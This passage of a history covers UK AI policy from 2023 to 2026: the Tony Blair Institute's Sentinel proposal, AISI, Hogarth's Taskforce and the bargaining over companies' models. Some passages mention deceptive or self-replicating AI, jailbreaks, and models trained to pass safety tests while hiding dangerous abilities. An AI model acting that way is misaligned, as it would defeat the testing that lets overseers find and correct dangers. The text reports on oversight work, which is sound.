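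Phillips warned in that essay that the companies were "marking their own homework", a phrase Sunak used at the Royal Society in the same week. The shared wording is very weak evidence of influence, because it is a stock phrase in British politics and a critic of Sunak's speech used it too.

Phillips wrote that concern over the speed of AI progress was behind the government's decision to create the Taskforce. In April, however, officials had justified the funding mainly as a way to improve productivity and public services. Phillips may have known of a private motive that they left out, but he may simply have assumed that the Taskforce's later purpose was also the reason it was created.

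### How the three compare

| | Main danger | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth | God-like AI that escapes human control and may destroy humanity | Very hard to predict; estimates from a decade to half a century or more | Slow the race, spend more on alignment, government oversight |
| Clifford | Biological and cyber-attacks; chance of extinction "not zero" | Already possible, and more deadly within about two years | Learn to control models, global regulation |
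| Phillips | Superintelligence built by a few companies in a race | Cited company heads, who expected human-level AI or better by the early 2030s | Independent audits, an international laboratory, perhaps a cap on computing power |

Clifford's list of dangers is the closest to the one in the Royal Society speech, in which Sunak put weapons and cyber-attacks first and loss of control last. If Clifford influenced that speech, his public remarks suggest that he would have strengthened its first part. Its last part reads more like a cautious summary of Hogarth, who was by then running the Taskforce, though the extinction statement and the company heads offered Sunak the same thought. (Clifford might, of course, have been franker about extinction in private than on television.)

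The three agreed most closely in their concern about companies' power over AI. Hogarth objected to a few companies deciding everyone's future, and Phillips wrote that private control of superintelligence was in nobody's interest. When the presenter of the BBC podcast *Going for Growth* (2026) asked Clifford how he had come to work in government, he said he had wondered whether people really wanted to leave the future of AI to a handful of American firms.

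Somebody with that worry will want the state to have its own experts, who can examine a model without taking the company's word for it. This is also the main argument Sunak gave for AISI. We can't conclude that he got it from these three, because plenty of people who had never advised him held the same view in 2023. But the shared argument shows how advisers with quite different fears could all support the same institute.

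### Clifford's plan for growth

Clifford's later work for the Labour government suggests that any fear he had of AI did not turn him against growth. He led the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published on 13 January 2025, which makes 50 recommendations. Its stated aims are to grow the British AI sector, spread AI through the economy and improve products and services. In the version from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the first of the three main chapters is about laying the foundations for AI, and the other two are titled "Change lives by embracing AI" and "Secure our future with homegrown AI".

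On its own, the plan is weak evidence of what Clifford thought in 2023. Ministers had asked him about opportunities, so writing about them doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind about anything else. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, saw no conflict between pursuing opportunities and working on safety. Introducing the plan, in a passage that Ritchie and colleagues quote, he said that Britain should lead in seizing the opportunities of AI "as we have done on AI safety".

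Clifford's earlier statements are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. In the TalkTV interview, which briefly made him famous for predicting disaster, he also said that AI might cure diseases, make the economy more productive and help the country become carbon-neutral. In *Matt Clifford*, a question-and-answer page that the government published the week after the summit, he mentioned protecting the public from frontier AI and harnessing its "transformative opportunities" in the same sentence. When he left his post as AI opportunities adviser for family reasons in summer 2025, TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) called him "instrumental in establishing the AI Safety Institute".

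The BBC interview, from April 2026, is useful because it lasted more than an hour and no minister had set its terms. Clifford said Britain had "sleepwalked into economic disaster" and the British worker had gone 18 or 19 years without a pay rise. He said AI was perhaps the biggest opportunity to restart growth. He thought most of the gains from a new technology go to the people who adopt it, as railways had mattered more than the invention of the steam engine. He wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than anyone else. He worried about disrupted jobs and concentrated wealth. He did not mention extinction, though the presenter's questions were mostly about the economy.

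He said he had written a large section on AI sovereignty into the plan when the subject seemed "weird" and niche. He reasoned that AI might enlarge the world economy while too little of the gain reached Britain, which would then lose tax revenue just when it needed money to help people who had lost their jobs. He thought that having some successful British AI companies would keep part of the wealth at home and give ministers something to bargain with. He also wanted data centres in Britain because a crisis could cut off computing power bought from abroad, as Europe had found with energy after the invasion of Ukraine.

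These themes were not new. When ministers named Clifford as the Taskforce's adviser in April 2023, they had given it a similar mix of aims: sovereign capability, wider adoption and safety. That mix is much closer to what Clifford argued for in 2025 and 2026 than to the headlines about him in June 2023. This doesn't establish that he wrote the aims, since such language was common in industrial policy, but he didn't need to change his views to work on them.

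Hogarth and Phillips made proposals that could have conflicted with growth. Slowing the race to build AI would have delayed products as well as dangers, and Phillips admitted that his proposed international laboratory would make the work harder and more expensive. Sunak's government adopted neither idea. When the BBC presenter Amol Rajan suggested to Clifford that the world should slow down and collaborate instead of racing to build AI, Clifford said he didn't think it was right to try to stop the heads of the AI companies. He wanted Britain to have "a seat at the table".

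## The Tony Blair Institute report compared with what the government did

On 13 June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute published a report by James Phillips and three co-authors. It made many more recommendations to the government than Phillips did four months later in The Spectator, where he called for independent audits of AI models. Tony Blair and William Hague wrote the foreword, but Benedict Macon-Cooney was the lead author, according to The Independent's *UK should set up ‘national lab’ to become world leader in AI*. The report was the AI sequel to a science policy paper the two politicians had issued in February, which argued for a "strategic state" that organises itself around new technology.

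The report contains more than 50 recommendations, many of them specific enough to check against later policy. A list that long will match some later policies by luck, which is a reason for caution.

### A state that did not understand AI

Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought the British state knew too little about AI to govern it. They wrote that the people with the right experience worked mostly in private laboratories "and definitely not in the Whitehall system", meaning the civil service. Official advisers had overlooked the transformer, the design behind modern language models, until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They also complained that the latest AI strategies from the government, Cambridge University and the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI and data science) made "little to no mention" of AGI or large language models. This is a little unfair to the government, whose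 2021 strategy did discuss AGI.

Their other main complaint was that Britain relied too heavily on Google DeepMind, "a single US-owned and funded entity". In its coverage of the proposals, Times Higher Education cited an analysis that credited DeepMind with the vast majority of the top AI papers published by UK-based researchers in 2020. The report based its point about dependence on work by Phillips, one of its own authors, and Paul Nightingale.

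The Tony Blair Institute report also said the UK was short of computing power. The country had 1.3 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 fastest machines, less than Finland or Italy. The report estimated that the government spent £200 million to £300 million a year on AI, just over 1 per cent of its research budget.

The report's proposals fill three chapters, on reorganising government, making AI safe and using AI. The chapter on using AI is the longest and covers welfare payments, the electricity grid, robots, data sets and the chip industry. Macon-Cooney stressed this part of the programme to The Independent, saying he wanted to "drive the growth of the next generation of superstar companies".

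### One sentence on existential risk

The report lists existential risk last of six kinds of risk, after technical, ethical, social, economic and security risks. It says in one sentence that badly aligned systems smarter than humans might pursue their objectives through "the seizure of ultimate control", and gives no probability or argument. Biased hiring software, intrusive facial recognition, disinformation and unemployment all come earlier in the list, but the report does not rank the six kinds of risk and says only that they differ in likelihood and scale.

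The report treated extinction more seriously than the number of sentences about it suggests. It proposed that the government discuss international bans on AI that can copy itself or deceive people strategically, and warned that AI agents, which act on their own instead of assisting a person, "may ultimately prove too dangerous" to develop to a high level. It also called for world leaders to sign a statement on AI like the manifesto against nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued in 1955. These positions suggest concern about harms much worse than biased hiring.

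Still, "safe, democratically controlled AI" was a much bigger theme. The authors called it perhaps Britain's greatest opportunity for leadership, and gave three reasons for not leaving the technology to companies, even though many had so far behaved responsibly:

- Competition discourages companies from putting safety first.
- A company that controls advanced AI could become more powerful than the state.
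- A government cannot regulate something that it neither understands nor can predict.

Phillips had already made this case in public, in a post in his newsletter about securing "liberal democratic control", which the report cites in a footnote.

### Sentinel

The report's most ambitious idea was a national laboratory "to test, understand and control safe AI", provisionally called Sentinel, with three objectives.

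The first was to work out how to examine advanced AI systems for safety while devising regulation. Sentinel would also work on containing dangerous systems and on designing models that were easier to interpret and control. It would keep some of its tests secret so that companies could not train future models on the questions and pass tests the models should fail.

The second was to keep Britain and its partners close to the most advanced AI research, so that governments had advice they could trust. Sentinel might, for example, judge whether superintelligence was likely within two years, and help coordinate a slowdown. It was supposed to understand the most advanced models without making AI more capable, unless safety improved too. This is difficult because researchers who learn how a model works often learn how to make a better one.

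The third was to pay for research that companies neglected. The report expressed concern that commercial laboratories were putting too much into large language models, which might be vulnerable to misuse. It recommended that the state look for more interpretable kinds of AI that could do similar things more safely once built at scale.

They also set four conditions, which they called red lines, and expected the laboratory to fail if the government crossed them. The laboratory needed enough money to work at the cutting edge, and the freedom from bureaucracy that ARIA enjoyed. It needed a technical expert in charge, such as the leader of a top industry laboratory, and tight security, both to keep dangerous models from hostile states and to contain the models.

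The Tony Blair Institute report noted that DeepMind had been spending about £1 billion a year, mostly on salaries and computing, and argued that it was "better not to fund something at all" than to fund it too little to matter globally. DeepMind's budget is a slightly high benchmark for Sentinel, because DeepMind builds frontier models and a laboratory that only examined them should cost less. A laboratory that also had to invent alternatives to large language models might not be cheaper.

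The Tony Blair Institute report proposed that Sentinel loosely resemble CERN, with other countries able to join and share the research. Sentinel would also become the "brain" of an international regulator, ideally within five years. The regulator would work like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Companies could begin by volunteering the code and details of their models. Later, international law might make membership compulsory above a certain size, or companies might have to put their most capable models through Sentinel's tests before supplying them to member governments.

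All this rested on an unusual view of regulation, summed up in the report as "regulation is research; research is regulation". A car inspector knows what a working brake is, but in 2023 nobody could write an equivalent rule for a language model, because researchers kept discovering new abilities in models already in use. Any rule about dangerous abilities would need tests that did not yet exist, so the people writing the rules had to work alongside the people inventing the tests.

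A good objection to that arrangement is that a laboratory that relies on companies for access and staff is badly placed to punish them. The authors were aware of this danger, at least for the Taskforce. They wanted staff from the Taskforce and the companies to spend a year in each other's organisations, under a code of conduct to limit "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. But they insisted that the code must not be onerous.

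### How close AISI came to Sentinel

The government announced AISI four and a half months later. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out three functions for it: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information among companies, governments and the public. The first two are close to what Sentinel was for. AISI would also take up promising research that others were neglecting, much as the Tony Blair Institute had wanted, and its mission "to minimise surprise" resembles Sentinel's job of watching for sudden advances.

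The report and the government differed most over how much power a state research body should have. The government accepted that the state should do the research, but rejected the idea that research and regulation were one task. Ministers wrote that AISI "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not declare any system safe and had no responsibility for decisions about release. Companies could still choose whether to give it access to their models.

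AISI was also a British body with foreign partners, whereas Sentinel was meant to have foreign members. AISI had agreements with the American AI Safety Institute and with Singapore at its launch, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its chair, Hogarth, was an investor, not the head of a frontier laboratory, although ministers also planned to recruit a chief executive.

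AISI had far less money than Sentinel would have had. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* gives it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the following four years, about a sixteenth of the DeepMind figure. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. By the Tony Blair Institute report's own rule, AISI should perhaps not have existed. But AISI went on to test leading models before their release, which suggests that the report overestimated the cost of examining models, or at least of making a useful start.

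### Eleven proposals and their outcomes

Sentinel is only one of the proposals that can be checked against events. The table gives it beside ten others.

| Proposal of 13 June 2023 | What happened | Under way before publication? |
|---|---|---|
| The Taskforce's chair reports directly to the prime minister | Adopted on 18 June 2023, though Hogarth also reported to the technology secretary | Yes, since 24 April |
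| Dissolve the AI Council | Adopted. The council last met on 21 June 2023, and the government announced its end on 7 July | Probably. Ministers had promised a review in March |
| More than £100 million for the Taskforce | Adopted in part. In November 2023 ministers promised AISI yearly funding for the rest of the decade | In part. Ministers called the £100 million "initial" in April |
| Create Sentinel | Adopted in part. Sunak announced AISI on 26 October 2023, without regulatory powers | In part. Sunak announced access to companies' models on 12 June |
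| Ten times the planned AI computing power, and an exascale computer within a year | Adopted in part. Funding for AI computing rose in November 2023, but the exascale computer stalled in August 2024 | In part. The March Budget had £900 million for computing |
| £2 billion a year for ARIA | Not adopted. Its budget is due to reach £400 million a year by 2030 | No |
| Wind down the Turing Institute's AI work | Not adopted. The institute was still operating in November 2026 | No |
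| A joint No 10 and DSIT team, focused on AI | No close match until 24 July 2026, when a later government put an AI taskforce at its centre | No public sign of it |
| Seek founding principles with all countries, including China | Largely adopted. 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley declaration on 1 November 2023 | In part. Ministers announced the summit on 7 June |
| A UN framework on the most urgent dangers | Not adopted at the summit. Countries agreed in November 2023 to cooperate as an informal network | No |
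| A new AI regulator in the medium term | Not adopted. Ministers kept to existing regulators in February 2024 | No. The March white paper had ruled one out for the time being |

The government acted fastest on the Taskforce chair and the AI Council, and it had started on both before the report came out. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the government's April press release, said that the Taskforce would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government had also already modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, a comparison the institute developed at length in its report. The institute wanted the chair to answer to the prime minister and be shielded from normal Whitehall processes. When ministers appointed Hogarth, the government said he would have the "agility and delegated authority" of the vaccine team, but he still reported to both the prime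 minister and the technology secretary.

The report probably did not prompt the closure of the AI Council, although the timing makes its influence more plausible here. This committee of outside experts had advised the government since 2019. On 13 June the report recommended abolishing it, and the council held its final meeting eight days later. The minutes record a senior DSIT official presenting plans for a looser group of advisers to replace it (AI Council, 2023). Eight days was probably too short for officials to draw up those plans and tell 19 eminent people that they were no longer needed as a group.

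The UK government's *AI Council* (2023) says that the members' terms were ending and that the March white paper had promised to review the council's role. The first explanation is a bit weak. Terms lasted up to three years and the council was four years old, so ministers must have extended some terms or appointed some members later. They could have done so again, but chose to let the council lapse. The promise of a review is better evidence that ministers were considering that choice before June.

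The Tony Blair Institute report recommended replacing the AI Council with more advice from leading technology companies and a new generation of researchers. DSIT instead invited the council's former members to join a wider pool of individual advisers "to expand the diversity of input", as the minister Paul Scully told Parliament in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023).

The AI Council had also been more alert to foundation models than the report implied. In an undated policy paper on the models, the council said its networks of experts could help the government respond quickly. The paper mentions the creation of DSIT in February 2023, so it was written after ChatGPT's release and does not refute the charge that official advisers had missed these models before then. At their last meeting, the council's members agreed that the country should aim to influence AI technologies before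 companies released them. This was also one of the main conclusions of the report, which called for the council to be abolished. The council did not credit the report and may have reached the conclusion independently.

### Computers and money

The report's proposal on computing power is unusual in giving a number. The government planned to buy 3,000 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, for a shared facility called the AI Research Resource. The institute thought this was a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train one model, and asked for 30,000. It also wanted an exascale computer, which performs a billion billion calculations a second, within a year instead of by 2026.

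Funding for the shared facility rose steeply. At the summit in November 2023, ministers increased it from £100 million to £300 million, according to Reuters' *Britain to invest 300 million pounds in AI supercomputing* (2023). Later that month, the chancellor's Autumn Statement added £500 million for AI computing over two years, according to UKRI, the government's main research funding agency. The total of £800 million was eight times the original sum, not far from the tenfold increase in the report. This is one of the better matches, because the scale of the increase is fairly distinctive and it came after publication. But it is weaker than it looks, because anyone aware of OpenAI's spending would have advised ministers to buy more chips, and the report's tenfold figure measured chips rather than money.

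The Tony Blair Institute report called for an exascale computer to be running by the summer of 2024. Labour cancelled £800 million of funding for the machine, planned for Edinburgh, after it won the 2024 election, then allocated £750 million for it in June 2025, according to Raconteur's *Spending review 2025*.

ARIA's budget will rise from £220 million to £400 million a year by 2030, according to The London Weekly's *£55 billion research boost to power Britain’s next wave of breakthroughs*. That is a fifth of the £2 billion a year the authors proposed. As ARIA's chair, Clifford had a more obvious reason to like this idea than any of their others, but either he did not press for it or he failed to persuade the Treasury.

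The joint team came three years and two changes of prime minister after the report. In July 2026, Andy Burnham's government created an AI Taskforce beside No 10, with a chair who reports directly to the prime minister, and moved responsibility for AISI there too. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* described this as the first time AI had been "at the very centre of government". If so, Sunak's government had not built what the Blair report recommended. Burnham's ministers cited the Vaccine Taskforce as their model, not the report.

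### The quarrel over the Alan Turing Institute

The authors wanted to close the Turing Institute's AI work and spend the money on Sentinel. They wrote that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge", and that lack of money did not fully explain this, because Mila in Montreal and EleutherAI, an open-source research group, had achieved a lot with fairly small budgets. They thought moving the institute to modern AI would require so many staff changes that starting again would be easier. The institute would have kept its work on digital twins, computer models of real objects or systems.

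Sir Adrian Smith, the Turing Institute's director, told Times Higher Education that the comments about it were "ill-informed" and that the Blair institute had not sought "a wide network of opinions and perspectives". He defended the Turing Institute's record in applying AI and data science to national problems and in bringing together experts from universities, industry and charities. He said it was "uniquely placed" to advise the government on AI, and that ministers should invest significantly in the field.

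The acknowledgements partly support Smith's objection about consultation. They thank people at DeepMind, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Oxford Internet Institute and several AI companies, but nobody from the Turing Institute. Smith was hardly neutral, though, since he ran one of the bodies the report proposed to cut and sat on the AI Council, which it proposed to dissolve. The report also cited an earlier attack on the Turing Institute from within the profession, by the data science and AI section of the Royal Statistical Society.

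The disagreement was partly about what the institute was for. Smith described an institute that applies AI to public problems and convenes experts, which it could do well without building frontier models. The report judged it by whether Britain was at the frontier.

Later governments preferred to redirect the Alan Turing Institute. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, proposed that it focus on national security, defence and sovereign capability, as the science minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament (*Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Staff had alleged that Kyle threatened its funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025), and in August the institute agreed to do more defence work.

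An independent review, UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* (April 2026), found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged the institute's value for money and fit with national strategy "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted the institute to have a single mission centred on resilience, security and defence. Some critics had called for its closure, but by November it was making "positive progress", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

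The report was right that the institute had problems, but the government never accepted the report's remedy. George Williamson, the institute's new head, now makes one of the report's arguments. He said in October 2026 that Britain needed its own AI so that it would not depend on foreign systems that others could switch off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*).

### Influence, or a shared set of ideas?

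The government quickly adopted the proposals it had already begun to carry out and partly adopted those that many people were asking for. It left alone nearly everything original to the report: the attack on the Turing Institute, the huge budgets, and a laboratory with regulatory power and a role in slowing down AI. This suggests that the report did not drive policy, because if it had, its most original proposals should have done about as well as the rest.

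The timing also makes it harder to credit the report with the government's actions, because Sunak had already announced the summit and the companies' promise of access to their models. The report acknowledged that he was ahead on diplomacy, saying that the prime minister had "rightly begun this conversation already". Journalists had also reported by then that he would suggest an international regulator modelled on the IAEA, so that comparison was not unique to the report.

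The Bletchley declaration, agreed at the summit in November, closely matched what the Tony Blair Institute report had recommended: a loose agreement on basic principles, without legal force, that would include China. But most summits produce declarations without legal force, and Clifford had said on television a week before the report that China should hear the same message about AI. The report may have strengthened the case for inviting China, but the similarity cannot establish that it did.

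Sentinel is still the proposal most likely to have influenced the government. No minister had publicly proposed a permanent state laboratory for testing AI models before 13 June, and by November there was one. But the promised access to models was of little use unless someone in government could examine them, and within a week ministers were saying that the Taskforce would use that access to build better tests. The government was therefore going to have a testing team anyway, and the report could at most have helped to make it permanent or to persuade ministers that the team should do its own research.

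There is another explanation for the similarities, which is that the authors and the government were listening to some of the same people. The acknowledgements include Hogarth's co-author Nathan Benaich and Marc Warner, the head of the AI company Faculty. Warner sat on the AI Council, and officials quoted him welcoming the Taskforce in their April press release. Phillips had worked in No 10 under Johnson. Ideas could have travelled through such people in either direction, and the authors may have known roughly what ministers were planning and recommended a bolder version of it. (Think tanks do this often. It is a good way to be proved right.)

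Blair himself seems an unlikely source for the details. Two days after publication, the journalist Tim Smith (2023) asked him in *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain* how the government could make companies label deepfakes when people can easily edit the labels out. "I'm not sure of what the answer is at the moment," Blair replied, though he thought there should be strong penalties. He was also unsure how to stop an AI tutor from telling children falsehoods, and suggested putting "the changemakers and the policymakers in a deep conversation together". If he spoke to Sunak or his ministers privately, he probably stressed urgency more than the design of a laboratory.

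Support from both Blair and Hague could still have mattered, because it made it harder for either party to call a state laboratory for AI safety eccentric. Labour kept AISI when it came to power in 2024, though it might well have done so without Blair.

### Adoption and public trust by 2025

Two years later, the Tony Blair Institute was worried about people who did not want to use AI. Its survey of more than 3,700 adults found that 38 per cent saw AI mainly as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. More than half of those who had never used AI regarded it as a risk, compared with a quarter of regular users. The institute treated this as a reason to get more people to use AI. Using AI may make people less wary of it, but the figures are also consistent with people avoiding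 AI because they already distrust it.

The institute's ambitions for Britain had become more modest. The 2023 report had called for the country to be close to the frontier of AI, and had warned that the chance to get there was disappearing. Jakob Mökander, the institute's director of science and technology policy, now said that Britain had little prospect of competing with the United States and China in developing AI, and that its best hope was to lead the world in adopting it. This was partly a change of emphasis, since the longest chapter of the 2023 report was about using AI. But that report had also called for a laboratory that could match the AI companies' expertise, and for the money to build it.

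Mökander made much the same case for trust as the March 2023 white paper, and thought the UK would not become an AI superpower without "broad public trust". The institute recommended five ways to win it: regulating responsibly, giving more people access to AI, showing them practical uses, publishing evidence of the benefits and teaching AI skills across the country.

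## The Taskforce's records: what Ian Hogarth built

When the Tony Blair Institute proposed a national AI laboratory in June 2023, the government already had a unit with £100 million to spend that it could turn into something similar. Ian Hogarth became chair of that unit, the Foundation Model Taskforce, that same week. He left a fuller record than the other advisers because he published four progress reports in his first year and gave evidence to a House of Lords committee. Most of it is in his own words, so it is better evidence of what the Taskforce did than of who deserves the credit.

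### From adoption to safety

In April the Taskforce's main job was to help the country use AI. The UK government planned to spend some of the money on "public service procurement", hoping that orders from public services would create opportunities for British firms. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told peers on the Communications and Digital Committee that he chaired a group that gave the Taskforce ideas (*Large language models*, 2023). Some of the ideas involved working with government call centre staff, and none was about defence.

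At the same hearing, on 12 September, Hogarth recalled that Sunak had given him a different instruction, to "rapidly build out a research team" that could help the government work out the right guardrails. As Hogarth quoted it, the instruction did not mention adoption.

Hogarth had not formally dropped the earlier aims. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, asked whether the Taskforce was now about reducing risks rather than creating opportunities. "No, not at all," he replied, calling it "a sequencing challenge" in which the risks came first because neglecting them could do large-scale harm. In UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a statement of 19 September, ministers also still expected the Taskforce to find uses for frontier models in the public sector. But in April officials had promised the first pilots in public services within six months, by late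 October, and Hogarth mentioned none in either of his reports that autumn.

The Taskforce changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023. In its first progress report, published that day, Hogarth wrote that AI systems with greater skill in programming or biology could increase the threat of cyber-attacks and biological weapons (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). He gave these "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason for the new name. Ministers told Parliament that the change acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluating such risks.

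The new name also narrowed the Taskforce's subject. Foundation models include small, cheap ones that an organisation can adapt and run for itself, but a unit for frontier AI had little reason to study them. Ben Brooks of the company Stability AI told the Lords committee that most uses of AI across the economy would need such models.

Ministers completed the change of purpose in November, when they turned the Taskforce into AISI, which took over the safety research and testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept what it called the "other core parts" of the Taskforce's mission, which were finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. Those aims had justified the Taskforce's funding little more than six months earlier.

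### Counting researchers

Hogarth measured the Taskforce's progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. When he arrived, DSIT had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience. The table shows the team after that. Its figures come from the progress reports, except for September's count of ten researchers, which Hogarth gave to the Lords.

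| Date | Researchers | Combined years of experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | – |
| September 2023 | 10 | Over 50 | 4 |
| October 2023 | Not given | 150 | 11 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 | Over 20 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not given | Not given |

This measure is odd because one professor with 20 years in the field adds as much to it as four people with five years each, though four people can run more tests. Hogarth also didn't say whether he counted part-time staff in full, which matters because Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford.

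The researchers' combined experience tripled in the seven weeks before the summit and then rose by only an eighth in about three months. Two well-known recruits had left or were leaving by February 2024, according to the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). In May, Hogarth gave the number of researchers instead of their combined experience.

Hogarth's starting count of one researcher annoyed Lawrence. He told the Lords that he had been working with the government for seven years and was "at the frontier of these technologies". He added that the AI Council, on which he had sat, had spent years linking officials to researchers. Hogarth was counting only full-time employees of the department who had worked on frontier models, of whom there was probably only one. But a reader of the progress reports could easily think that the British state had known nobody who understood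 AI until June 2023.

Even so, hiring this team was a real achievement. Hogarth told the Lords that the people he wanted could earn ten times as much in the private sector. In his second report, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published on 30 October, he wrote: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." By then he had attracted researchers from DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of AGI. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, followed in February. (A potential recruit had told Hogarth the previous July that he might never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving".)

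### Advisers, partners and demonstrations

In September 2023 the advisory board had seven members. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, and Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. Three came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, was there to connect the Taskforce with the summit.

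Harding pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and she thought Hogarth was building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth asked for patience, said more members would follow, and suggested that Stokes-Lampard could speak for patients who use ChatGPT to diagnose themselves before seeing a doctor. This was a weak answer, since one doctor can hardly represent everyone AI might affect. In October he did recruit Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, but by February they had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating". Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, then took charge of the work on society.

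The Taskforce's choice of partners reveals more about its interest in extinction risk. The first four included the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement in May, and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. In October Hogarth added Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their overseers, to study how humans might lose control of AI. Other partners worked on more familiar dangers, including Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which helped to design tests of social effects.

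At the summit the team gave ten-minute demonstrations on four kinds of risk: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In one, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class. Emran Mian, the DSIT official responsible, told the MPs that much of the work had not been peer reviewed. The work had been rushed, and its purpose was to give ministers something concrete to discuss.

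In March 2023 ministers gave existential risk one line in a text box, but by November the government was paying people to test for one form of it, loss of control. This testing was the Taskforce's most important contribution to the change this history describes, though loss of control was only one of its four subjects and the team spent much of its effort on weapons and hacking.

Hogarth compared his reports with the updates that start-ups send to their investors. All four also invite researchers to apply for jobs. Writing for those readers, he had more reason to list new colleagues than to describe a plan that failed. The reports contain almost nothing about what the team found before May 2024, who in government opposed it, or who made the main decisions. In the fourth, Hogarth left readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy" he had overcome.

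Hogarth also counted the Taskforce's age from his own arrival. On 30 October he wrote that it was 18 weeks old, which would mean it began in late June, but ministers had announced it in March and funded it in April. Clifford's weeks as its adviser came before late June, so the progress reports don't help us judge what Clifford did.

### The bargain over access to models

Researchers could do little for the Taskforce without models to test. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised Sunak access at their meeting in May, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). On 12 June he announced that they would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. His officials had negotiated the wording but not the technical details.

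The phrase could mean several things. The companies might hand over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They might install a model on secure government computers, where officials could ask it about classified subjects. Or they might keep the model on their own machines and send officials a link, which would let the companies watch every test. Even "early or priority" was ambiguous, because a company could give the government priority over other users without giving it access before the public.

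The government asked for the weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. The companies also expected that other governments, including undemocratic ones, would demand whatever Britain received. Officials soon realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and withdrew the request. They admitted in private that the request had been a mistake, and concluded that they needed the companies' goodwill more than they needed the weights.

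TIME's account of the request comes from unnamed insiders, and Clifford gave MPs a different impression on 8 November 2023. "We have not asked at this stage for full model weights," he told them, explaining that the planned tests did not need them. Perhaps he meant only the current round of talks, since he had joined the department at the end of August, after the request that TIME describes. TIME's version is more likely to be right, because Irving told the magazine on the record that AISI "will ask again, more intensely" if it needs weights in future, which implies that someone had already asked.

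Hogarth mentions neither the request nor the refusal in his reports, but his wording about access became more cautious. In September he wrote that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", which was more than Sunak had announced. In October he wrote that the Taskforce had been working with them to "secure" access. Clifford told the MPs in November that the agreements with the three companies were "very complex documents" and that negotiations continued.

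Some researchers feared that a company that could read the test questions might train its model to behave well on those questions while leaving the dangerous ability in place. The companies therefore agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. Clifford called this "logging-free access" and said that the government's inputs would not go into any future version of a model. The testers would not type classified information into a company's computers.

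They get round that restriction by asking about something similar and harmless. Irving explained that a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus could give the same advice about a dangerous one. This works well for general laboratory skill. It seems less reliable where a company has removed information about dangerous viruses from the training data, because the model might then give much better advice about the harmless one.

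Testers who use a model through an interface can measure how well it programs or plans experiments, give it tools and see how long it works by itself, and look for "jailbreaks", tricks that make it ignore its safety rules. They need its weights to look inside it for signs that it is hiding an ability, or to retrain it to see what it would do if somebody removed its safeguards. Hogarth's plans for September 2023 included both these kinds of research, which his team could still do on models whose makers publish the weights.

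The method is also better at finding dangers than at ruling them out, because a model that fails to explain how to make a weapon might do so if the testers asked differently. Irving told TIME that the science was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks", and that some of the necessary experiments were possible only inside the companies.

Clifford defended the settlement on the principle that governments should test a model in whatever form the public would get it. They should test a chatbot by chatting with it, a model that customers can retrain by retraining it, and an open model with access to the whole model. This makes sense if the worry is that a terrorist will misuse a released model, but less so for the danger Hogarth described in his April 2023 essay, a machine that escapes its makers' control, because that could happen before release.

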